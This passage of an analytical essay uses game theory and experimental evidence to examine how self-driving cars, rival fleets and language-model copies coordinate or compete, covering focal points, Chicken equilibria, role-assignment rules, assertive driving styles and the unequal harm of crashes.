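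However, Sourbut and colleagues prove that tolerance can also be harmful. No matter how slight the agents' tolerance is, there is a game whose only exact equilibrium is ideal for everyone but in which the agents may end up with almost nothing. Suppose two agents each get 100 if both choose A and 0.9 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by choosing A, whatever the other does. But if both start at B, either would gain only 0.1 by switching alone, and agents that ignore such a small gain will stay there.

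This is partly why Sourbut and colleagues measure collective capability separately. For fully rational agents, it places the group's result on a scale from the worst equilibrium to the best available outcome. Travellers with a collective capability of 0.5 would get at least 51 each, halfway between 2 and 100. They might achieve this by communicating, binding themselves to a claim or following a norm, and the measure doesn't specify which. Greater individual capability doesn't provide any of these, so the fourth step of the argument needs agents to become better at cooperating as well as at pursuing their own payoffs.

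### Small differences between good outcomes

The travellers have trouble because each can always gain a little by undercutting the other. The cars on the narrow street have no such gain available, and they disagree only slightly, about which of two good outcomes to reach. Several experiments have examined that kind of disagreement.

People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Schelling expected focal points to work even when the parties' interests conflicted somewhat. He thought that if coordinating matters much more than how it is done, rational players will accept the smaller share when an obvious cue points that way.

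Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this with two neighbouring Chicago buildings, the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building. According to the instructions in their *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*, each person imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and chose a building. Both would get $100 if they chose the same one and nothing otherwise. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower, which gives two random players an 82 per cent chance of matching.

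The researchers then changed the imaginary payments so that one player would get $101 at the Sears Tower and the other $101 at the AT&T Building, with the less favoured player still getting $100. Only about 60 per cent now chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. Players risked losing $100 by failing to meet, even though meeting at their preferred building would have earned them at most $1 extra.

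In a second experiment, students in pairs each chose X or Y and were paid real money only if they picked the same letter. X was meant to stand out. In the unequal games, the first player earned more if both chose Y, and the second earned more if both chose X. The alignment scores in the table were calculated the same way as before.

| Payoffs for matching (lower, higher) | Collective alignment | First players choosing X | Second players choosing X | Chance of a match |
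|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | 1 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | 0.986 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | 0.87 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | 0.57 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Coordination was worst when the players' goals were nearly identical. With ten cents at stake, most players in both roles chose their partner's preferred letter, like two drivers who each wave the other through. With a dollar or more at stake, most chose their own preferred letter, like two drivers who both go.

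Crawford and colleagues suggest that people first guess how an unreflective partner would choose and then pick the best reply. Suppose a player thinks the partner has a 52 per cent chance of choosing X, the letter that pays the partner more. When the payoffs are $5 and $5.10, X is worth $2.60 to the player on average and Y about $2.45, so the player chooses X. When the higher payoff is $6, Y is worth $2.88, more than X, so the player chooses Y. If seven in ten people reason this way and the other three reason one step further, the predicted share of people choosing each letter is within ten percentage points of the actual share in all three unequal games.

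Later studies confirmed the drop in coordination. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated the X and Y games with 142 students in Germany. The expected rate of coordination was 93 per cent when payoffs were equal and about 50 per cent at every level of inequality. The politeness did not reappear, since even at the smallest difference slightly over half of the students in each role favoured the letter that paid them more.

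In that experiment, each student justified a choice in a message to a teammate. When payoffs were equal, 48 of the 56 students whose messages might show some strategic thinking started from the fact that X stood out. When payoffs differed by about four euro cents, only 9 of 92 did, and 70 started from the assumption that people go for the higher payoff. One student wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other team to think so too, and therefore held out for the better payoff. The small difference drew the students' attention away from X, the cue that would have helped them.

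Higher stakes may not make people disregard a small difference in payoffs. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), 288 students each chose once between A and B, for about 50 pence, £5 or £15. With equal payoffs, the expected rates of coordination were 75, 72 and 96 per cent, so the largest stake helped. When one player stood to get a fifth more than the other, the rate was about 50 per cent at all three stakes.

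This counts against an argument based on the seriousness of a crash, but the experiment doesn't quite settle the matter. Parravano and Poulsen multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, so the amount in dispute also grew, from 10 pence to £3. A worse crash makes failure more serious but leaves the dispute at five seconds. The closest evidence is the one-dollar difference between the Chicago buildings, where a common stake a hundred times as large was not enough, but that money was imaginary.

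The available options matter too. Isoni and colleagues report an experiment by Faillo and others in which players chose among three options. One paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another paid the reverse. When the third option paid 9 to each, 69 per cent chose it, presumably because equality made it stand out. When it paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent did. Unequal payoffs can therefore help people coordinate if they make one fair outcome stand out, but the narrow street has no third option in which both cars lose 2.5 seconds.

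Cues that give the players different roles also seem to work better under a conflict of interest than a prominent label does. In games described by Isoni and colleagues, two players claim discs on a table and are paid only if they don't both claim the same disc. They coordinate more often if each player has their own nearer disc than if both discs are equally far away. Conflict still reduces their success, but the cue helps. The rule "the car nearer the gap goes first" is this kind of cue because it picks out one car rather than an action that both must take.

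Rival taxi companies usually wouldn't know each other's payoffs, but that doesn't remove the problem either. Isoni and colleagues expected people to follow cues more readily if they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. But players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who could see the conflict, because they couldn't disregard their own payoffs. Players who had no exact information did better, though still not as well as those who knew they had no conflict.

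### Where the five seconds fall

Cars on the narrow street avoid the Traveler's Dilemma but still face the problem of the two buildings. Once they are in an orderly passage, the risk of a crash or a standoff gives them strong reasons to stay in it, but that risk doesn't help them choose between orderly passages in the first place.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about the cars, because people find it hard to ignore a small advantage, whereas engineers can program a car to ignore it. If a car's software treats every delay under ten seconds as zero, the car has no preference between the passages and can follow any cue. Its company would lose at most five seconds per meeting. Even one such car may be enough, because if it always waits for a rival that always goes, both get through.

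If both cars ignore a five-second delay, their goals are identical in choosing who goes first, and a standoff between them is miscoordination in the strict sense. If both try to avoid the delay, each may be holding out to go first. The third step therefore depends less on how terrible a crash would be than on how each company has programmed its software to treat a five-second delay.

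## Two self-driving cars on a street wide enough for one

If both companies program their cars to ignore a five-second delay, the cars have nothing to dispute on the narrow street, but one still has to go first. Solving the street's payoff table shows how much of the trouble would remain without the dispute.

### Three equilibria

Let *C* be each car's loss in a crash, *D* each car's loss when both wait, and *d* the loss to a car that waits while the other goes. A car that goes while the other waits loses nothing. So far, *C* has been 1,000,000 seconds, *D* has been 30 seconds, and *d* has been 5 seconds.

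Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses face. The street differs from the textbook version only in that a car that gives way does worse if the other car also waits, because then neither gets through. In the textbook version, a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too.

Besides the two orderly passages, which the cars rank in opposite order, there is a third equilibrium in which each car chooses at random. Suppose B goes with probability *q*. If A goes, it loses *C* whenever B goes too, an average of *qC*. If A waits, it loses *d* when B goes and *D* when B waits, an average of *qd* + (1 − *q*)*D*. These two averages are equal when *q* has the value

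*p* = *D* / (*C* + *D* − *d*).

If both cars go with probability *p*, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, since going and waiting cost it the same.

Even if nobody programs a car to choose at random, *p* shows how confident a car must be before it goes. A should go only if it estimates that the chance of B going is less than *p*. With a crash loss of 100 seconds, A needs to be more than 76 per cent sure that B will wait, and with a loss of a million seconds, more than 99.997 per cent sure.

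| In the random equilibrium | *C* = 100 | *C* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car goes | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Both go and crash | 5.8% | about one in a billion |
| Exactly one goes | 36.5% | 0.006% |
| Both wait | 57.8% | 99.994% |
| Average loss per car | 24 seconds | just under 30 seconds |

Making a crash ten thousand times worse for both cars almost eliminates crashes. Crashes then add about a thousandth of a second to each car's average loss, down from nearly 6 seconds. But the total loss goes up, because the cars now almost always stand still.

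This is a problem for the first two steps of the argument, in which the harm from a crash is the reason the cars' goals count as identical. Between the two columns, the collective alignment score rises from about 0.96 to 0.999996, while the average loss rises by a quarter.

### The same street with identical goals

Now suppose that each car's software minimises the total cost to both cars, so that their goals are exactly identical. Suppose also that both cars run the same software and nothing in the situation tells them apart. Whatever probability of going the software gives one car, it must give the other as well. The average total cost is

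2*Cp*² + 2*dp*(1 − *p*) + 2*D*(1 − *p*)²,

which is lowest at *p* = (2*D* − *d*) / 2(*C* + *D* − *d*). For the street this is 55 / 2,000,050, or about 0.0000275. The cars are therefore slightly less likely to go than when each counted only its own delay, and a standoff is again almost certain.

Two cars with identical goals have an average total delay of 59.9985 seconds per meeting. That is about a hundred-thousandth of a second less than for two cars that each count only their own delay.

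An engineer could not do better by changing only one of the cars. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) that when all players share one payoff, the best strategy that interchangeable players can all use is always an equilibrium, meaning that no change to a single player improves the result. On the street, a car that always went would usually save 55 seconds. But about once in 36,000 meetings the other car would go too. A crash counts as two million seconds lost, so on average the crashes would exactly cancel the savings.

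Their own example also involves two self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another to work, and the taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they both make the same trip. If both taxis must use the same strategy, the best one is to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. When one taxi tosses a coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does, so they can average 2 only if both change strategy.

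Emmons and colleagues also show that, outside some special cases, a best common strategy that relies on chance is unstable. If one taxi becomes even slightly more likely to drive home, the other does best by always driving to work. They treat this mainly as a hazard, since small errors could upset a team's coordination. On the narrow street, the instability also helps, because even a small difference between the cars gives each a reason to take a different role.

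### Telling the cars apart

Suppose the street is on a slope and both cars follow the rule "the car going downhill waits". The car going uphill goes first, the other loses five seconds, and their total delay falls from about 60 seconds to 5.

| Average total cost in seconds | Nothing tells the cars apart | Downhill car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Each car counts its own delay | 59.9985 | 5 |
| Both cars count the total | 59.9985 | 5 |

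The rule doesn't change any payoff, but neither car gains by breaking it alone, because following it leads to an orderly passage. This is true in both rows, so cars with slightly different goals and a rule do far better than cars with identical goals and no rule. The standoff happens because the cars have no way to assign roles, and has almost nothing to do with the five seconds in dispute.

This result applies to cars that behave alike. Two companies' cars may run different programs, and if one always waits and the other always goes, that difference determines which car goes first, as the slope does. But each company has to write its program without knowing the other's. Since a car should go only if the other is at least 99.997 per cent likely to wait, two cautious programs would both wait.

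Roles also help when the payoffs differ from those in the street example. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each player gets 3 if both defer and loses 1 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, they average 2.5 each. With a signal that tells one to go and the other to defer, they average 4. A player benefits from following the signal only if the other player follows it too.

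Agents can also get their roles by chance. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) build on Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot give themselves different roles using only deterministic rules. They train agents on a game that rewards two players only if they choose different actions. Each agent draws a random number, shares it with the others and is ranked by it. Agents trained this way always succeeded, while agents without the ranking succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing.

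Two taxis could do the same by radio, each drawing a number and the higher number going first. Each would then lose 2.5 seconds on average, whereas the downhill rule always makes the same car wait. Because the cars draw before either moves, they can draw again if they tie. If each car instead chose at random whether to go or wait, both might go and crash, which is why the best common probability of going was so close to zero.

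Experiments with language models show the same problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 plays of various games, found that two copies of one model tend to do well when they need to choose the same action, but tend to duplicate each other when they need to choose different ones. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help, because it gives neither copy a reason to be the one that differs.

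Language models also do not reliably choose at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), independent copies of a model played the same side of a game in which they should, in theory, agree half the time. When the models reasoned before answering but had no random-number tool, the copies agreed at least 83 per cent of the time in almost every case. With such a tool, agreement fell to about half for several models, but not all.

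Giving the agents different labels is not enough either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and the agents had to collect all eight within ten steps. With one agent called "Leader" and the other "Follower", they never succeeded when the models ran without random sampling. The agents picked the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

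Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out from the scene whether a task needed dividing and which part belonged to its role. Across all their ball-picking, surveying and searching tasks, this raised the success rate to 99.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict each other. Likewise, knowing which car is going downhill helps on the street only if both cars' software follows the rule that the downhill car waits.

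The rule can be very simple. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seated five copies of a model round a table with five forks, and each copy needed the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, none can eat. Five models, since replaced by newer ones, got stuck in 25 to 90 per cent of runs, compared with 13 per cent for agents acting at random. The worst of them never got stuck in 20 runs once its instructions told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random worked equally well.

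### Cars that watch each other

A natural objection is that real cars slow down, creep forward and watch each other rather than making one blind choice between going and waiting. So a false start loses them a couple of seconds instead of a million.

Suppose that every two seconds each car tosses a coin to decide whether to edge forward or hold back. If both do the same thing, they stop and try again. Half of the attempts succeed, so a meeting takes two attempts, or four seconds, on average. These cars can go half the time because they can brake before they collide, whereas cars making a single blind choice would have to hold back almost every time to avoid a crash.

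Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned this gradual approach into a model of a self-driving car that meets another vehicle at an unsigned junction, or a pedestrian crossing the road. On each turn, both parties choose at the same moment whether to go fast or slow. In the model's solution, each chooses at random, with a chance of slowing that rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them slows, the other passes first.

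Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. The pedestrians yielded more as the vehicle got closer, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they valued avoiding a "crash" at only three seconds of their time, when one would expect millions of seconds for a real collision. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second with a safety operator on board, so the experiment supports the gradual increase in yielding but is weak evidence about how people behave when a crash would be serious.

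Two cars that only watch each other may still fail to settle who goes first. As Soni and Fox point out, if both parties knew each other's positions and speeds exactly, one would always be slightly closer and could go first. In practice, each is uncertain about where the other is, so they may disagree about who is closer. Two copies of a deterministic program might also creep forward, stop and start again at the same time, much like the agents that kept picking the same ball. The cars need a way to turn a small difference in their motion into a clear decision about which one goes and which one waits.

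### The opinion-guided strategy

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a strategy that does this. News reports of self-driving cars from one company blocking each other prompted the work. Designers usually decide in advance which solution a car will aim for. Qi and colleagues instead list all the acceptable joint outcomes, which on this street are either car going first while the other waits, and leave the choice open until the cars meet.

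Each car's software keeps a number that the researchers call an opinion. On the street, a positive opinion could stand for going, a negative one for waiting and zero for neither. The software estimates the other car's opinion from its movement and keeps adjusting its own in response. In the simplest example, where two robots must choose different charging bays, the first robot's opinion *z*₁ changes at the rate

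−3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂)),

where *z*₂ is the second robot's opinion. The second robot uses the same formula with the two opinions swapped. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps the opinions from growing without limit.

The first term pulls an opinion back towards zero, and the second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion. Near zero, the push is stronger than the pull. While the difference between the opinions is small, it grows at a rate of 15 times its size per unit of time, so it doubles about every 0.05 units. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the robots choose different bays.

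Both robots can run the same program because it doesn't assign a role to either of them. It amplifies whatever difference exists between them when they meet, using the kind of instability that Emmons and colleagues warned about. If their opinions started exactly equal and nothing disturbed them, they would stay equal. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers "almost every" starting point, though sensor noise should make a perfect tie very unlikely.

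The guarantee also depends on a pairing rule, which sets how a car responds to the other's opinion. On the street, the rule is to take the opposite role. More generally, the rule must match each opinion the other car might hold with an action that fits everything that car might do while holding it. Qi and colleagues call a car "rational" if it always chooses an action belonging to at least one acceptable outcome. They prove that a pairing rule that meets this condition is necessary and sufficient for coordinating with every rational car that doesn't react.

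If the other car is also adjusting its opinion, the two cars' pairing rules must be compatible. They are compatible when each car's rule is to take the opposite role, because if A's role is the opposite of B's, B's is the opposite of A's. The same strategy therefore works with a car that has a fixed plan, a car that adapts, or an exact copy, as long as the push between opinions is strong enough and the opinions settle before the cars have to act.

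### Three simulated tests

Qi and colleagues tested the strategy in three simulated settings. In the first, a car merged from a slip road in front of or behind another vehicle. The other vehicle either held a randomly chosen speed or used the same strategy with a random bias. All 100 merges were safe in both cases.

In the second, two robot arms carried cubes across a shared table. They succeeded in all 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when neither arm responded to the other's opinion. When one arm was the permanent leader, they succeeded in 11 of 20, partly because the other arm kept waiting even when the leader was delayed.

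In the third setting, which closely resembles the narrow street, two vehicles meet in a corridor with a side space where either can pull in. Each has its own destination and loses time by waiting, so their goals are not identical. The researchers paired four strategies and ran each pairing 100 times. One strategy always aimed for the first vehicle to pull in, and another always aimed for the second to do so. A third gave priority to whichever vehicle was nearer.

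| Success rate (%) | Vehicle 2 expects vehicle 1 to pull in | Vehicle 2 expects to pull in itself | Vehicle 2 uses "nearer goes first" | Vehicle 2 is opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 expects to pull in itself | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Vehicle 1 expects vehicle 2 to pull in | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Vehicle 1 uses "nearer goes first" | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Vehicle 1 is opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

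Fixed plans worked only when they matched, and then they worked every time. The nearer-first rule failed about a quarter of the time even when both vehicles used it. When they were almost equally near, noise and delay could make them disagree about which was nearer, and the rule needs both to pick the same car. The opinion-guided vehicles had no sharp boundary at equal distance, and a brief misreading didn't change where their opinions settled.

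When one vehicle was opinion-guided, the encounter succeeded whichever of the other strategies the second vehicle used. The vehicles' different goals did not prevent this, which fits the calculation that a standoff depends far more on roles than on a few disputed seconds. In a larger simulation, ten opinion-guided vehicles all reached their destinations without a collision or deadlock, though the researchers assumed that no vehicle would meet more than one other at a time.

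### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume that both cars have the same list of acceptable outcomes and the same pairing rule. Qi and colleagues compare this shared knowledge to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. It is less demanding than agreeing in advance who goes first, but rival companies would still need a way to establish it. Each car must also be able to tell from the other's movements whether it is likely to go or wait, which may be difficult if both are stopped.

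The theory covers two agents choosing between two options. With three or more cars at a junction, their opinions may not settle into compatible roles, and Qi and colleagues leave that problem open.

By contrast, the requirement that the other car be rational is very easy to meet on the street. A car goes first in one of the two orderly passages and waits in the other, so even a car that always goes counts as rational. An opinion-guided car will give way to it every time. This avoids both the crash and the standoff, but the same company's car loses the five seconds at every meeting, so a rival could gain by programming its cars never to yield.

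## Where the interests of self-driving cars diverge

According to the first step of the argument, it isn't worthwhile for a company to program its cars never to yield, because the harm from a crash would far outweigh the few seconds saved. That comparison fits two similar cars meeting once on a narrow street. It applies less well when a company chooses one driving style for millions of meetings, and it hardly applies when cars delay each other without coming close to a collision.

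### Taking advantage of a cautious car

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used game theory to study who gives way when a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a self-driving car. As he explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. A self-driving car removes that doubt, so a pedestrian can step into the road and expect it to stop, as long as it has room to brake.

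On the narrow street, a car should go only if the other is almost certain to wait. Other drivers can rarely be that sure about a human driver, but they can be about a car known for never risking a crash. So the more a company fears a crash, the more safely others can push in front of its cars.

Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars might take advantage of one another. A car could save time by cutting in front of another that will reliably brake, and if many cars did so, congestion could get worse. Most analyses, he writes, assume that self-driving cars will cooperate.

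This prediction came from a model, and UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* mentions that Millard-Ball had not yet tried stepping in front of a real self-driving car. People also need to recognise such a car before they can exploit it, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. But people in San Francisco became familiar with Waymo's cars and how they drove. Bindley (2025) recalls in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars used to wait if another driver reached a stop sign at the same moment, and reliably let other drivers in.

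Self-driving cars that yield to everybody are slow, which Millard-Ball saw as a possible obstacle to their adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz. One passenger who spoke to Bindley had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos but until recently avoided them for trips downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

### Driving style as a competitive choice

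Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in San Francisco. The passenger who had avoided downtown trips now takes them, and thinks the cars drive at least as well as an Uber driver. But a pedestrian was unhappy that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

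Assertiveness may help both cars or only one. If two cars on the narrow street would otherwise both have waited, an assertive car cuts its own delay from 30 seconds to 0 and the other's from 30 to 5. But if the other car would have gone first anyway, the assertive car only shifts the five-second delay onto it.

Waymo's explanations mostly cover assertive driving that helps everyone. Ludwick says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His colleague David Margines argues, in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other road users expect. But Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off at the same time as the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn, which is harder to justify as helping others.

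The safety record doesn't show whether the new style is riskier. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but that figure doesn't separate the new style from the old. Margines says that the more human behaviour made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The cars can also still be too cautious. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader complains of Waymos that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

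Tesla lets the driver choose how assertive the car should be. Its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human remains responsible. The driver picks one of five "speed profiles". Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max goes further in both respects.

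EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla promoted its Mad Max driver assistance mode on social media as perfect for drivers who were running late. According to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information about the mode about a week after its release. Some drivers had said that it could exceed the speed limit.

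Owners could once set their own top speed, but Tesla's head of AI confirmed in August 2026 that the company would not restore this option. The Chinese news report *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the profiles change from one software update to the next. Some owners find the Standard profile too fast, while others find that even the Mad Max profile sometimes drives below the speed limit. Other cars therefore can't easily predict how aggressively a Tesla will drive, and two Teslas may behave differently because their owners chose different profiles.

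Passengers in a hurry gain from assertive driving if it gets them there sooner, and operators gain if it attracts customers or lets each car complete more rides. The evidence for these gains comes mainly from satisfied passengers and company statements, and includes no measured journey times. Most of the drivers these cars meet are still human, but a simple game shows what might happen as rival fleets meet more often.

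Suppose two companies each choose between a courteous fleet, which follows a fair rule about who goes first, and an assertive one, which always tries to go first. The table gives each company's average loss, in seconds, per meeting between their cars.

| | B's cars are courteous | B's cars are assertive |
|---|---|---|
| A's cars are courteous | A loses 2.5, B loses 2.5 | A loses 5, B loses 0 |
| A's cars are assertive | A loses 0, B loses 5 | A loses 4.5, B loses 4.5 |

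The 4.5-second figure is based on the assumption that two assertive cars edge forward and brake until one gets ahead, like the coin-tossing cars on the narrow street. Each car loses an average of two seconds to these false starts. One of them then waits five seconds, which adds an average of 2.5 seconds per car.

Whatever B does, A loses less time with assertive cars: 0 seconds instead of 2.5 if B's cars are courteous, and 4.5 instead of 5 if they are assertive. The same is true for B, so both companies choose assertive cars and lose 4.5 seconds per meeting, though they would lose only 2.5 if both chose courteous ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each company lost more than five seconds when two assertive cars met, it would do better to be courteous towards an assertive rival. The game would then be Chicken, with each company wanting to be the assertive one. Reliable brakes reduce the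 time lost when two assertive cars meet, which makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely.

A crash may still be as bad as losing a million seconds, but a company choosing a driving style has to multiply that loss by the chance of a crash. In this example, a company benefits from assertiveness as long as two assertive cars crash less than once in two million meetings. If a crash is as bad as losing a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the limit is once in two billion. The first step of the argument is only about the size of the losses, so it can be true even when both companies have good reason to compete.

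Hammond and colleagues recognise the general problem, and list competition among the pressures that can give AI agents undesirable dispositions.

### Who gets hurt and who pays

A crash may also harm one side much more than the other. Suppose a 2,400-kilogram car and a 1,200-kilogram car, both travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, collide head-on and stick together. The wreck then moves at 10 kilometres per hour in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's velocity has changed by 20 kilometres per hour and the lighter car's by 40, so people in the lighter car are jolted more violently.

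A crash is still the worst outcome for both cars, but if it is only a fifth as bad for the heavier car, that car can accept about five times the risk before waiting becomes the better choice, so it has less reason to yield.

The imbalance of harm is greatest between a car and a person on foot. At low speed, a collision that badly injures a pedestrian may leave the car's passengers unhurt. The harm to the car's side is then largely legal liability, public disapproval and remorse among the company's staff.

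*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys on how Americans weigh a self-driving car's passengers against others when the car cannot avoid killing someone. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

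The participants were less keen to own a car that minimised casualties. When they imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others.

Another survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points between different programs. They gave the program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as something to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, since people want others to have the self-sacrificing car while they ride in one that protects them. The buyers' goals are therefore symmetric but not identical, like those of the rivals for a prize.

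Regulators could require every car to minimise casualties, but most participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government imposed such a rule and 59 if it didn't. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

These survey answers concern imaginary dilemmas and come from paid online participants who had little experience of self-driving cars in 2015. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) finds, in the same data, that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred casualty-minimising cars. Since most cars carry only one person, the conflict may be milder than the family scenarios suggest.

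The surveys also left out uncertainty, which matters more in ordinary driving. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle when its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. A car makes a less extreme version of this choice whenever it decides how much room to leave a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other. Their paper *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* cites Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles, under which the main purpose of such vehicles is to improve safety for all road users. A fleet could reduce total deaths and still not achieve this if it moved some of the remaining risk from its passengers to cyclists.

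How much a crash matters to the company that controls the software depends partly on who pays for it. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving vehicles, and predicts that this will force them to build cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists. With Tesla's supervised system, NHTSA holds the human driver "fully responsible". IT之家 notes that owners pay the speeding fines, although Tesla decides how fast the car goes in each driving profile.

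A company that bears only a tenth of the cost of a crash can tolerate ten times the risk, for the same saving in time, as one that bears the full cost. With driverless taxis, it is harder for the company to shift that cost onto others, because there is no human driver to take the blame.

### From one encounter to a whole network

Cars mostly affect each other by taking up space. In the route example from Sourbut and colleagues, both cars take the motorway and each gets a payoff of 3, although they would average 4 if they took different routes.

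| | Car B takes the motorway | Car B takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A takes the motorway | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 2 |
| Car A takes the coast road | A gets 2, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Sourbut and colleagues observe that the cars' objectives conflict because they can't both have the motorway to themselves. Adding a crash to the payoff table would raise the cars' alignment score, but both would still take the motorway.

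The example also works with thousands of cars. Suppose that congestion reduces the value of the motorway by up to 3 and that of the coast road by up to 2, in proportion to the share of cars using each. If a share *x* takes the motorway, the motorway is worth 6 − 3*x* to each car on it, and the coast road is worth 2 − 2(1 − *x*), or 2*x*. Even when every car is on the motorway, the motorway is worth 3 and the coast road only 2, so no car switches.

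The average payoff is highest, at 3.2, when one car in five takes the coast road. The improvement is smaller than with two cars, but it is also hard to sustain. Cars on the motorway would get 3.6 and those on the coast road 1.6. A car that switched to the motorway would gain 2, while all the others together would lose 2, with each losing very little.

Hu and colleagues point out that much of the research on controlling self-driving cars assumes that the vehicles pursue a common objective. They consider this assumption restrictive when vehicles differ in their preferences, priorities or attitudes to risk.

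Empty cars add a further conflict. Millard-Ball imagines spectators leaving the Super Bowl, each of whom has told a self-driving car to be waiting at the kerb. A car could do this by circling the block and creeping along the last stretch as slowly as possible until its owner appears. One car doing this would be annoying, but 70,000 cars doing it, one for each spectator, would cause gridlock. At five metres each, they would form a line 350 kilometres long even if they were bumper to bumper.

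Where parking costs more than driving around slowly, owners can save money by having their empty cars circle. Suppose an empty car saves its owner $4 by circling for an hour and delays 500 other cars by five seconds each. The other cars lose about 42 minutes in total, and the owner pays nothing for that delay. The circling car loses nothing in a jam, so its interests differ from those of a car with a passenger, which needs traffic to move. Both still have an interest in avoiding a crash.

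It is uncertain how much robotaxis will cruise to avoid parking. Waymo reported empty miles in California, but its cars presumably drove many of them to reach their next passenger.

The common-interest description fits best in the few seconds when two similar cars could collide. It fits less well when a company chooses a driving style, because small gains add up over millions of encounters while the extra risk in each may be tiny. It fails for a road network as a whole, because cars compete for space even when no crash is possible.

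### What could bring the interests back together

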